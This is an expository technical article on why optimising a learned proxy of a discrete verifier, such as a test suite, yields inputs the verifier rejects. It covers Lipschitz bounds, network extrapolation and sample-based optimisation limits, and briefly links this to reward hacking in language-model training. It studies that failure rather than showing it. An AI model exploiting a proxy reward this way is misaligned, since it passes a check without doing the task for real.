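# Why gradient-based optimisation of a learned approximation to a discrete verifier finds inputs the verifier rejects

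## The discrete verifier, its learned approximation and the optimiser

A discrete verifier is a procedure that either accepts or rejects an input. Examples include test suites, proof checkers and validity rules for molecules or equations. Engineers often want to find an input that the verifier accepts, but many of the most effective search methods in machine learning follow a gradient, which an accept-or-reject answer does not provide. A common workaround is to train a smooth model, usually a neural network, to imitate the verifier, and then follow the model's gradient towards higher scores. The search then tends to stop at inputs that the model scores highly but the verifier rejects. Researchers who design proteins and materials call this objective hacking, and those who train language models call it reward hacking or over-optimisation.

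### Why a verdict gives no gradient

The verifier V returns V(x) = 1 when it accepts the input x and V(x) = 0 when it rejects it. The running example is a program judged by a test suite. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (M and Karmakar, 2026) uses a version small enough to write out. A program is a string of tokens, each of which is one of six operations on an integer: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate or square. The tests are eight input–output pairs determined by a hidden target program of four tokens. Here, V(x) = 1 if x reproduces all eight outputs, although the paper records a finer score, the fraction of pairs matched. For ordinary software, V takes about a dozen lines of code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that runs a candidate against its tests and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise, including when the run takes longer than three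 seconds.

Suppose the target is "add 1, double, square, subtract 1", which turns 3 into 63. Replacing "double" with "triple" turns 3 into 143, so the verdict drops from 1 to 0. No program lies halfway between these two, so defining a slope requires placing programs in a continuous space. One simple way is to give each of the four positions six numbers, one per token, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for the others. Each program is then a point z in a 24-dimensional space, and any other point can be rounded to a program by choosing the token with the largest number at each position.

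The gradient of a function f is the list of its slopes along each coordinate,

∇f(z) = (∂f/∂z₁, …, ∂f/∂z_d),

and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Now apply V to the rounded point. A slight change to z leaves the largest number in each group where it was, so the program stays the same and so does the verdict. The gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists. It fails to exist only on the boundaries where two numbers tie, and there the verdict can jump by a full 1. Counting the fraction of tests passed does not help, because a staircase with eight steps is flat almost everywhere too.

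*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that piecewise-constant functions have zero gradient almost everywhere, which is the usual reason for replacing them with a surrogate. She, Pei and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in software testing. In *NEUZZ*, their ideal objective returns 1 when an input triggers a bug, and they describe it as "mostly containing flat plateaus and a few very sharp transitions".

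### The pipeline

During the search, the workaround replaces V with a proxy f, a differentiable model fitted to a finite set of V's verdicts. V remains the oracle, the source of the true score. In other applications the oracle is a simulator, a laboratory test or a known mathematical function. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar et al., 2021) and *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describe essentially the same procedure. For a program and its test suite, the procedure is as follows.

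Someone runs the suite on n programs and stores the pairs (xᵢ, V(xᵢ)). M and Karmakar use 1,000 random programs per task. The next step is to embed the programs in a continuous space. The 24 numbers above are one option, and *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) does something similar by turning each discrete design into real-valued logits, the raw scores from which a model computes each token's probability. The other common option is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder maps a discrete object to a point in a continuous "latent" space, and the decoder maps points back to objects (*Actively Learning what makes a Discrete Sequence Valid*, 2017).

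Then comes the fit. Training picks the weights θ of the proxy that minimise the average squared gap between prediction and label,

(1/n) Σᵢ (f_θ(zᵢ) − V(xᵢ))²,

or, since the labels here are 0 and 1, a logistic loss, which lets one read f(z) as a probability of acceptance. After that the weights stay frozen. Training moves the weights and holds the data still, whereas the search holds the weights still and moves the input:

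z_{t+1} = z_t + η ∇f(z_t).

Here η is the step size. Trabucco and colleagues start from the best input in the data set and take 50 such steps. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* uses 100 steps with η = 0.1 on discrete tasks and 200 steps with η = 0.001 on continuous ones. The last point is rounded or decoded back into a program, and V is run on it only after the search has ended. In offline optimisation, no labels can be added to the original set, so the result of that final call can't correct the search. Kim and colleagues contrast this with active learning, which adds the results of new oracle calls to the training set between rounds.

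Two constants describe how tame a proxy is. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in value to distance moved, so that for any two points

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L ‖z − z′‖.

The smoothness constant β is the same bound applied to the gradient:

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ β ‖z − z′‖.

The two constants are easily confused, but a function can have the first without the second. The ReLU function max(0, u), a standard building block of neural networks, never changes faster than its input, so L = 1. But its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so its derivative has no Lipschitz constant, as *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) notes. V applied to a rounded point has neither constant, because its values on opposite sides of a boundary between accepted and rejected points differ by 1, however close the points are. The formulas for f's two constants do not include V.

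The pipeline sometimes works. Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, applied it to a CPU simulator with 11,265 integer parameters. They trained a network to imitate the simulator, followed the network's gradient to better parameters and put those back into the simulator. The simulator's average error against measured timings was then 23.7%, compared with 25.0% for expert-chosen settings. A gradient-free search with the same computing budget never got the error below 100%. It probably helped that the oracle gives a graded score and that the training settings were sampled uniformly from the whole range of plausible values, which left fewer unlabelled regions for the search to enter.

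Gradient-based optimisation has worked less well in fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. She et al. trained a network to predict which branches of a program an input would exercise and used its gradient to choose which bytes to change. They reported three times the branch coverage of ten rival tools. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, reran methods of this kind on 23 programs and found that the original claims did not hold and that standard fuzzers almost always did better. They attribute this partly to the approach itself, because a smooth approximation differs from the program exactly at its branches and jumps, which are the places a tester cares about. They also blame incomplete training data and weak baselines in the earlier work, so the failure to reproduce the claims cannot be attributed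 to gradient-following alone.

### Off-distribution inputs and adversarial optima

An input is off-distribution when the process that produced the labelled inputs puts little or no probability in its neighbourhood. In the 24-number embedding, every labelled program sits at a corner whose coordinates are all ones and zeros. The first gradient step takes the search off-distribution, to a point between corners where there are no programs and hence no labels. Rounding returns the point to a program, but that program may not resemble the labelled ones. Searches through a decoder's latent space can also go off-distribution. *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES* (2024) reports that searching a latent space for arithmetic expressions frequently produces invalid strings such as "ssin(xxx)". *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*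 (2021) attributes such outputs to the search entering areas without training data, where the decoder is unreliable.

An adversarial optimum is an input at or near a maximum of the proxy that the oracle rejects or scores poorly. It can arise without an adversary. Trabucco and colleagues describe "adversarial" inputs produced by several steps of gradient ascent from an ordinary data point. Their explanation is that valid inputs often form a thin surface in a high-dimensional space. Off that surface the proxy overestimates in some places, and gradient ascent moves towards those places because the proxy scores them higher.

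M and Karmakar measured something similar on their token programs, using selection in place of gradients. They drew N random programs and kept the one with the highest score. When they scored programs by running them, the average fraction of tests matched rose from 0.079 at N = 1 to 0.831 at N = 2,048. When they used a linear model of token counts instead, the winner's model score kept rising with N, but the true fraction peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104. They made this proxy shallow on purpose, and they call the experiments minimal. In a larger domain of about ten billion programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling. Searching harder against a weak proxy can therefore produce adversarial optima without any gradient, but the effect on the true score varies with the domain.

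### Proxy error, verifier error and exact relaxations

When a search returns a program that doesn't work, f may have scored it highly even though V rejects it. This proxy error is the failure at issue here, and running the tests exposes it immediately. Recent work uses this set-up. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) replaces the program that executes unit tests with a model that predicts whether each test would pass, and keeps real execution as the reference. *Aletheia* (2026) studies models that score code without executing it and, citing earlier tests, calls them brittle even against edits that leave the code's meaning unchanged.

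V may also accept a program that is wrong on some input the suite omits. The fault is then in V, and even a perfect proxy would have the same fault. Rerunning the suite does not change the result, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026). *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also separates the two faults, noting that test suites leave inputs uncovered, while learned reward models do not have that limit but only approximate correctness.

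A smooth approximation to V can also be built without learning. If V checks a logical formula, replacing "and", "or" and "not" with operations on real numbers gives a differentiable function directly from V's definition. This relaxation agrees with V on discrete inputs by construction, but may disagree with it at values in between. For example, if "and" becomes multiplication, two statements with values of 0.6 each round to true, but their conjunction has a value of 0.36, which rounds to false.

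Daniele and van Krieken (2026), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, study a relaxation that avoids even this. Their problem is Boolean satisfiability, which means finding true/false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true. Each variable becomes a real number, positive for true and negative for false. "And" becomes the minimum, "or" the maximum, and "not" a change of sign. A minimum is positive exactly when all its arguments are, and a maximum is positive exactly when at least one is. Provided no value is exactly zero, the sign of the final score therefore matches the Boolean verdict on the rounded values, so a positive score always means that V accepts.

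Gradient ascent on this function also fails by getting stuck. For example, "(A or B) and not B" is true when A is true and B is false. If ascent starts at A = −2, B = −1, the score is min(max(−2, −1), 1) = −1, and only B affects it, so ascent raises B. Once B crosses zero, "not B" becomes the smaller term and ascent pushes B down again. B keeps oscillating around zero and A never moves. On random satisfiability problems from the SATLIB collection, plain ascent succeeded in 0.9% of runs, and adding uniform random noise to the variables raised that to 74.5%. On one family of large industrial-style problems, no variant solved any.

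An exact relaxation requires V's internal logic in a usable form, which is rarely available when V is a test suite that runs arbitrary code. She et al. considered deriving a smooth version of a program from its instructions, but judged that this would take too much computation for real software. The remaining option is to fit f to V's verdicts.

### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting adversarial optima from a learned proxy has four steps, and each could fail separately.

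1. **Finite labels.** Training constrains f only through the inputs that someone ran through V. There are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, token programs of length twelve, so 1,000 labels cover fewer than one in two million.

2. **Many interpolants.** An interpolant is a function that reproduces every label in the training set, whatever it does elsewhere. Infinitely many exist, they disagree about unlabelled inputs, and the labels cannot settle which is right. The choice falls to the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure. This step weakens if the modeller knows enough about V's structure to rule most of the candidates out.

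3. **The optimiser selects for overestimation.** Write f as V plus an error term e. Ascent raises the sum, and nothing in the update rule distinguishes a rise in V from a rise in e. The step fails if the search stays where e is small, or if e happens to slope towards inputs that V accepts.

4. **Smoothness limits speed, not error.** A small Lipschitz constant means that f cannot climb quickly, so the search has to travel further to reach a high score. It does not make V agree with the score when the search arrives.

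## What a finite set of labels says about unlabelled points

Infinitely many functions fit the same finite set of labels, so any conclusion about an unlabelled input needs a further assumption about the function. The usual assumption is that functions of practical interest change little between nearby inputs, so an input close to an accepted one is probably acceptable too. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change, makes this assumption precise. Together with the labels, it determines the exact range of values possible at each unlabelled point. For a discrete verifier, that range nearly always contains both verdicts.

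### The McShane–Whitney envelope

Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and reproduces n labels, so that g(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Moving from xᵢ to x changes the value by at most L|x − xᵢ|. Since this holds for every label,

max_i (yᵢ − L|x − xᵢ|) ≤ g(x) ≤ min_i (yᵢ + L|x − xᵢ|).

These bounds are known as the McShane–Whitney envelope, and |x − xᵢ| can be any distance, including one between strings.

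No one can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. The upper bound, U(x), is the minimum of a set of cones, one rising from each labelled point with slope L. Each cone is L-Lipschitz, so their minimum is too. At a labelled point xⱼ, the cone from xⱼ has the value yⱼ, and no other cone is lower there because any labels that an L-Lipschitz function can fit satisfy |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L|xᵢ − xⱼ|. So U fits every label and is itself one of the functions that it bounds. The same argument with the signs reversed works for the lower bound. Every value between the bounds is also attainable, since a weighted average of two L-Lipschitz interpolants is another one.

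For example, suppose V rejects x = 0 and accepts x = 1, and take L = 2. At x = 3, the rejected point allows values from −6 to 6 and the accepted point allows values from −3 to 5, so any value from −3 to 5 is possible. If scores are restricted to the interval from 0 to 1, every score in that interval is still possible at x = 3, because clipping a function to the range of its labels does not increase its Lipschitz constant, as *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) notes.

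An input counts as predicted to pass when the proxy scores it above 1/2. A proxy with this constant is guaranteed to stay above 1/2 only where 1 − 2|x − 1| > 1/2, which means within 0.25 of the accepted point. It is guaranteed to stay below 1/2 within 0.25 of the rejected point. The labels therefore don't determine the prediction in the middle half of the segment between them. A smaller L narrows the range of possible scores, but the smallest constant that fits these labels is L = 1, which forces a straight line between the two points and still allows any score from −1 to 3 at x = 3.

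The envelope applies to V as well as to f. If f reproduces the labels and the two functions have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_V, then at a distance r from the nearest label they differ by at most (L_f + L_V)r. An engineer can control L_f through the design and training of the proxy, but must also know L_V to guarantee that f stays close to V.

### Why a verifier's Lipschitz constant carries no information

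Suppose V takes bit strings of a fixed length, and we measure the distance between two strings by the number of positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance). If V is not constant, it accepts some string a and rejects some string b. If we change a into b one differing bit at a time, the verdict starts at 1 and ends at 0, so it must flip at some step. The strings just before and after that step are at distance 1 and their verdicts differ by 1, so V's Lipschitz constant is at least 1. It is also at most 1, because verdicts never differ by more than 1 and distinct strings are at least 1 apart.

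Every non-constant verifier on bit strings therefore has Lipschitz constant L = 1, whether it checks a single bit or runs a compiler. Under this bound, the nearest neighbours of an accepted string can have any value from 0 to 2, and those of a rejected string any value from −1 to 1. Both ranges include 0 and 1 and only widen with distance, so the bound allows any unlabelled string to be either accepted or rejected, however many other strings are labelled. The same argument applies to the token programs described earlier, with changes to single tokens instead of single bits.

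Embedding the strings in a continuous space does little to change the conclusion. Let δ be the smallest distance between an accepted input and a rejected one. Any function that agrees with V on that pair has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/δ. In the 24-number embedding, two programs that differ in one token are √2 apart, so δ = √2 and the constant is at least 0.71. Knowing δ guarantees acceptance only for programs closer than √2 to an accepted one, and no other program is that close.

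A learned encoder could do better in principle. If it placed the accepted programs in tight clusters far from the rejected ones, δ would be large compared with the spacing inside a cluster, and we could infer from one accepted label that its neighbours are also accepted. But finding δ requires knowing where the rejected inputs are. From a sample, we can compute only the smallest distance between the accepted and rejected inputs in that sample, which is never less than the true δ and can overestimate it.

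A model may still predict the verdict on most random programs, since V may have regularities other than smoothness. But accuracy on average does not bound the model's error at a particular input, such as the one where the search ends.

### How many labels coverage would need

Some oracles, such as simulators and laboratory measurements, may well have a modest Lipschitz constant. Each label then limits the oracle's possible values at nearby points, and the question is how many labels are needed to cover the space.

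In the example with L = 2, an accepted label kept the proxy above 1/2 for a distance of 0.25. If distance in d dimensions is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm), the points within 0.25 of a label fill a cube of side 0.5, whose volume is 2^(−d). The unit cube has volume 1, so covering it takes at least 2^d labels. That many are enough if the labelled points are the 2^d points whose coordinates are all 1/4 or 3/4. For d = 20, that is 1,048,576 labels.

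The 24-number embedding would need about 16.8 million labels. There are only 1,296 programs of four tokens, so running the test suite on all of them would take far less computation. For programs of twelve tokens, the embedding has 72 numbers and would need about 4.7 × 10²¹ labels, while there are only 2.2 billion programs.

Real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and about 40 for ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs. They are unsure how accurate these estimates are. Ten dimensions would take about a thousand labels, which is feasible, but forty would take about 1.1 trillion. These counts cover only the surface on which the data lie, and gradient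 ascent on a proxy tends to leave that surface.

Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, express coverage through the fill distance h, the greatest distance from any point in a region to its nearest sample. They use it to bound the gradient gap, which is the norm of the difference between the proxy's gradient and the true one. If the gap is at most ε_g at the samples, and the proxy and the true objective have smoothness constants β_f and β_true, then everywhere in the region

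gradient gap ≤ ε_g + (β_f + β_true)h.

Bian and Xie also measured the gap on thirteen standard test functions in d = 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. For each function, they drew 10(d + 1) random points from a ball, trained a small network on the function's values and some estimates of its gradient, and measured the largest error in the network's gradient at 300 other points in the ball. The error was 0.055 times the typical size of the true gradient in a ball of radius 0.01, and 1.57 times in a ball of radius 3.2. The number of samples was the same at every radius, so h grew with the ball. Over the three smallest radii, shrinking the ball reduced the error only from 0.075 to 0.055. Bian and Xie attribute this floor to training error.

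These conditions were favourable because the true functions had gradients. For a verifier applied to rounded points, β_true does not exist, so the bound does not apply.

### How fitted models behave away from their labels

The envelope describes what is possible, but training picks out one function, and different classes of model continue beyond their data in different ways. A Gaussian process gives a convenient way to see this. It is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at two points. If the prior mean is zero, the average function after conditioning on the labels is

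f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with coefficients cᵢ that make f reproduce the labels.

The same formula describes some neural networks. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) builds on an earlier result that an infinitely wide network, trained to convergence and averaged over its random starting weights, equals a function of this form. The kernel then depends only on the architecture. The behaviour of f far from the data depends on how k(x, xᵢ) changes as x moves away.

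Many popular kernels decay with distance, so f returns to the prior mean far from the data. For example, with k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and the two labels from before, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, f is 0.20 at x = 3 and less than 0.001 at x = 5. With a prior of "reject", this rules out false peaks far from the data, but not near it. The highest point of f is about 1.10, near x = 1.35, and gradient ascent from the accepted point would stop there, at an unlabelled point that V may well reject.

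ReLU networks behave differently, because their kernel grows with distance. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent approaches a linear function along every ray from the origin. At distance t, its slope differs from a constant by at most a multiple of 1/t. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and straight lines fitted to them had an R² above 0.99. The single unit max(0, x) fits the two labels above and is linear along each ray, with the value 3 at x = 3 and 100 at x = 100.

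*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU classifier's highest class probability approaches 1 along almost every ray from the origin. The network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear (plus a constant) on each. A ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, so it eventually stays in one region. There, the gaps between the class scores grow linearly with distance, and the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the top class a probability that approaches 1.

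In the token programs, multiplying all 24 numbers by the same positive factor does not change which number is the largest in each group, so every point on a ray from the origin rounds to the same program. The verifier gives the same verdict along the whole ray, but the proxy's predicted probability of acceptance can keep rising towards 1.

The theorem does not specify which class gets the highest confidence, and it concerns unbounded inputs. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested networks on images, whose pixels stay between 0 and 1. On noise images, which contain no object, the networks' average confidence in the most likely class ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 over four data sets. The researchers then used gradient search to adjust each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence, and the average rose to 1.000 on all four.

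*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* gives a more reassuring picture.

In that 2023 paper, predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs left the training distribution, and the constant was often close to the best guess without seeing the input. For a verifier that rejects most inputs, that guess is "reject", which would be harmless. But this is only a general tendency among out-of-distribution inputs, and a search looks for exceptions to it. Confidence on the noise images was moderate until the gradient search adjusted them.

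Changing the architecture can limit this growth. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such layer keeps the average output of a very wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. In their small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off. The guarantee depends on which loss-minimising weights training finds, because they also prove that some of these weights make even a normalised network's output arbitrarily large. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an output class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

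A learned approximation whose scores are bounded between 0 and 1 can still give 0.99 to a program the verifier rejects.

Extrapolation succeeds when the model's assumptions match the target. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough data covering all directions from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the data covered only some directions. Similarly, networks of tanh units extrapolated tanh functions well, but not other functions. A verifier's accept-or-reject rule is not linear, so a proxy would need to match the verifier's structure in some other way.

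### Smooth fits and the law of robustness

A smaller L narrows the envelope, so one response is to limit the proxy's Lipschitz constant during training. Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) do this for models of walking robots in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*. They bound L by the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, which is easy to compute but usually overestimates the true constant. In one test, they trained networks to represent a shape that depends on a number z, with examples only at z = 0 and z = 1. Between those values, a standard network produced spurious jumps, while their smoother network produced a coherent sequence of intermediate shapes. Gradual change is a reasonable guess for shapes but a poor one for a test suite, where changing one token can reverse the verdict.

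Smoothness also requires a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke consider n noisy labels in d dimensions and a model with p parameters. Their law of robustness states that if f fits the labels more closely than the noise level σ² by a margin ε, then with high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ)√(nd/p).

Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters. With only that many, the Lipschitz constant of the fitted function must grow like √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping the constant fixed as d grows takes about nd parameters, which for 1,000 labels in the 24-number embedding is roughly 24,000 instead of 1,000.

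The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many distributions in high dimension d. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost all random points, so it is unlikely to match labels that are randomly +1 or −1. The probability that a given function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

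Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on a bounded space and obtain a weaker bound of order √(n/p). They also show that, in the worst case, an interpolating function of any size needs a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), because some of the n points in a bounded space must be close together. This constraint is weak in high dimensions, where 1,000 labels in 24 dimensions give only 1.33. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves that the rate also holds when the inputs form a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before it. Labels gathered during a search are also dependent, but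 a search that is making progress is not stationary, so this result does not cover it.

Peter also works out explicit constants, but he has not tried to optimise them. His version of the original theorem needs more than 11,000 labels even in the most favourable case and multiplies the bound by ε/512. The law is therefore better evidence about how smoothness scales with model size than about any particular proxy.

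More basically, the theorem does not apply here because it requires noisy labels, and a deterministic verifier has no noise. Bubeck and Sellke explain that without noise the model class might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere, in which case no lower bound could hold. Such a function exists for the token programs. With all 1,296 programs treated as labelled, the upper edge of the McShane–Whitney envelope has a Lipschitz constant of 0.71 and agrees with V on every program. Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law might hold without noise, but think that proving them would require analysing how training works.

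So a smooth proxy that is right about every program can exist, but smoothness and a perfect fit do not identify it. Bubeck and Sellke describe another smooth interpolant, which they use to show that their bound is nearly tight. Around each labelled point, place a bump that has height 1 at the centre and falls smoothly to 0 at a distance of 1. Multiply each bump by its label and add them up:

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖).

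If the labelled points are at least 1 apart, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere usually are, f fits any labels, even random ones, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. In the 24-number embedding, distinct programs are at least √2 apart, so f fits every verdict in the training set and returns 0 for every other program, including the hidden target if it is unlabelled.

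## Why accuracy on average does not make a proxy safe to optimise

The sum of bumps is useless for search, but it can score highly on an accuracy test. If V accepts only the hidden target and that target is unlabelled, the function still classifies 1,295 of the 1,296 four-token programs correctly, or 99.9%.

A proxy can also be accurate even if V rejects almost every input the proxy accepts. Suppose V accepts one input in a million, and the proxy accepts all of these but also one in a thousand of the others. The proxy is right on 99.9% of inputs, but it accepts about 1,001 inputs in every million, and V accepts only one of those.

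In general, if V accepts a fraction π of inputs and the proxy accepts all of those plus a fraction a of the rest, the share of good inputs among those it accepts is

π / (π + (1 − π)a).

For half of the accepted inputs to be good, a has to be about as small as π, which here is one in a million. To be 95% confident that a is below one in a million, a tester would need to check about three million randomly drawn bad inputs and find no mistakes.

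Such a proxy is still a useful filter if an engineer can run V on the inputs it accepts, because finding a good one then takes about a thousand runs instead of a million. But if an offline search returns just one input, its chance of being good is about one in a thousand, unless the proxy scores the good input above the thousand bad ones.

### PAC learnability and the choice of input

Learning theory usually describes accuracy in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability. Let F be the true function, which may be a verifier or a graded score. A class of functions is PAC-learnable over a distribution D if some learning algorithm, given enough labelled inputs drawn independently from D, returns a proxy f with a small average error on new inputs from D:

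E_{x∼D} |f(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε.

For any positive ε and q, the algorithm must achieve this with probability at least 1 − q. The number of labels it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/q and the size of the input. If f and F are both 0 or 1, the average error is the proportion of inputs that f gets wrong.

This guarantee covers inputs drawn from D, but an optimiser selects inputs by their score. Suppose a search returns each input at most C times as often as D produces it. The probability that f is wrong about the returned input is then at most Cε. If the search draws N programs from D and keeps the one with the highest score, as M and Karmakar did, C is at most N, because a program can be returned only if it is among the N draws. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 1% for ten draws and 100% for a thousand.

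Gradient ascent from a fixed starting point returns the same program every time, so if D is uniform over the 2.2 billion programs of twelve tokens, C is 2.2 billion. The bound is then useful only if the proxy makes no mistakes, and even an error rate of 0.1% allows 2.2 million.

Average accuracy is therefore enough for choosing among a modest random sample. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal version of this result. It uses a variant called PMAC ("probably mostly approximately correct") learnability, which requires the proxy to be within a constant factor of F on all but a small fraction of inputs. Functions are PMAC-learnable exactly when labels are enough to do well relative to a sampled set of candidates. But as Qian and colleagues point out, engineers usually want an input that is good relative to the whole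 search space.

### A function that is easy to learn and hard to minimise from labels

Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, prove that for some functions no algorithm can find the best input from the same labels, whether or not it fits a proxy. Their inputs are subsets of n elements, which can be written as bit strings of length n. A function of such subsets is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from adding a new element to a set is never larger than the gain from adding it to a subset of that set. Known algorithms can minimise any submodular function in polynomial time if they can evaluate it at sets they choose.

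The simplest version of the proof hides a set G of √n "good" elements:

F(S) = 1/2 + |S|/(2n) if S omits any member of G,

F(S) = (|S| − √n)/(2n) if S contains all of G.

The minimum is F(G) = 0. If n = 10,000, G has 100 members, and a uniformly random subset contains all of them with probability 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). In a billion random samples, every label will almost certainly fit the formula 1/2 + |S|/(2n). A proxy that uses this formula everywhere has an average error close to zero, but its minimum is at the empty set, where the true value is 0.5.

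No other method can do much better, because these labels contain no information about which elements belong to G. Returning all 10,000 elements includes G but gives a value of 0.495. Leaving out a random tenth of the elements would lower the value further if all of G remained, but that happens only about once in 40,000 tries.

With access to the oracle, the problem is easy to solve by evaluating the 10,000 sets that each leave out one element. The value is nearly 1 if the missing element is in G and about 0.495 otherwise, so these evaluations identify every element of G.

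The same obstacle applies to accept-or-reject labels. Suppose V accepts a set S when F(S) is below 1/4. The scores determine the verdicts, so the verdicts cannot contain more information than the scores. V would almost certainly reject every one of a billion random samples.

This simple version depends on the sampling distribution, since a data set that included the sets with one missing element would reveal G. To cover every distribution, Balkanski and Singer use a construction in which about half the elements are good, √n are bad and the rest are "masking" elements. If a set contains any masking element, its value depends only on how many other elements it has, so good and bad elements have the same effect on its value. Without masking elements, they have different effects only in larger sets. Because nearly half of all elements are masking, when n is large and the partition is random,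 a polynomial number of samples is very unlikely to include a larger set without one.

An algorithm can learn which elements are masking elements and exclude them, but it must then separate the √n bad elements from the n/2 good ones. Each bad element adds 1/(2√n) to the value, and each good one, after the first few, subtracts 1/n. Taking the same fraction of both therefore leaves the value near 1/2, while taking all the good elements and no bad ones brings it close to 0.

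The theorem is that, for functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm given polynomially many samples from any distribution can guarantee an additive error below 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) vanishes as n grows. Balkanski and Singer also show that tossing a coin to choose between the empty set and the full set achieves an average error of 1/2 with no data. In the worst case, then, the labels give an optimiser essentially no advantage over a coin toss.

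Samples are still enough for prediction, because the same class of functions is PAC-learnable over every distribution from on the order of n³ + n² log(2n/q)/ε² samples. The learning algorithm classifies each set by kind and fits a linear formula to each kind.

### Coverage and convex functions

An earlier theorem, from *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015), concerns maximum coverage. An example is choosing k sites for phone masts to reach as many people as possible, where a person within range of two masts counts once. With an oracle, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the site reaching the most new people achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Coverage functions are also PMAC-learnable over every distribution, to within any constant factor below 1.

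Despite this, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 2^(−Ω(√log n)) of the optimum from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution they come from, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". This fraction tends to zero as n grows, so no algorithm can guarantee a fixed percentage of the optimum. This limit applies when the number of people is polynomial in n. Without that restriction, the limit is n^(−1/5+ε) for any constant ε > 0, which is roughly 10% at n = 100,000. Both limits hold regardless of computing time, and both come from the same idea of good, bad and masking elements.

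Qian and colleagues print the first bound without the logarithm, as 2^(−Ω(√n)). This cannot be right, because Balkanski and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves a fraction of about n^(−1/4) on a suitable distribution for a broader class that includes coverage functions. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) gives the bound with the logarithm.

That paper also tries to get around the theorem by using more informative labels. In the phone-mast example, each label would list the people reached, not just how many there are. This allows a constant-factor guarantee under some sampling distributions, though not all. Qian and colleagues object that such labels are often unavailable in practice. The objection is weaker for a test suite, which normally reports which tests failed as well as how many.

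Both of these theorems concern discrete inputs. Minimising a function from samples can also be hard when the inputs are continuous, even if the function is convex and so has no suboptimal local minima in which gradient descent could get stuck. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) shows that even for PAC-learnable convex functions, a non-trivial approximation to the minimum can require a number of samples exponential in the dimension. As Qian and colleagues state the result, for a class of convex functions from the unit cube to the interval [0, 1], polynomially many samples cannot guarantee an additive error better than 1/2 − o(1).

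Assuming more about the shape of F does not remove the difficulty. Balkanski and Singer obtain strong lower bounds for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and for Lipschitz functions. Qian and colleagues read these bounds as ruling out offline optimisation even for functions with both properties.

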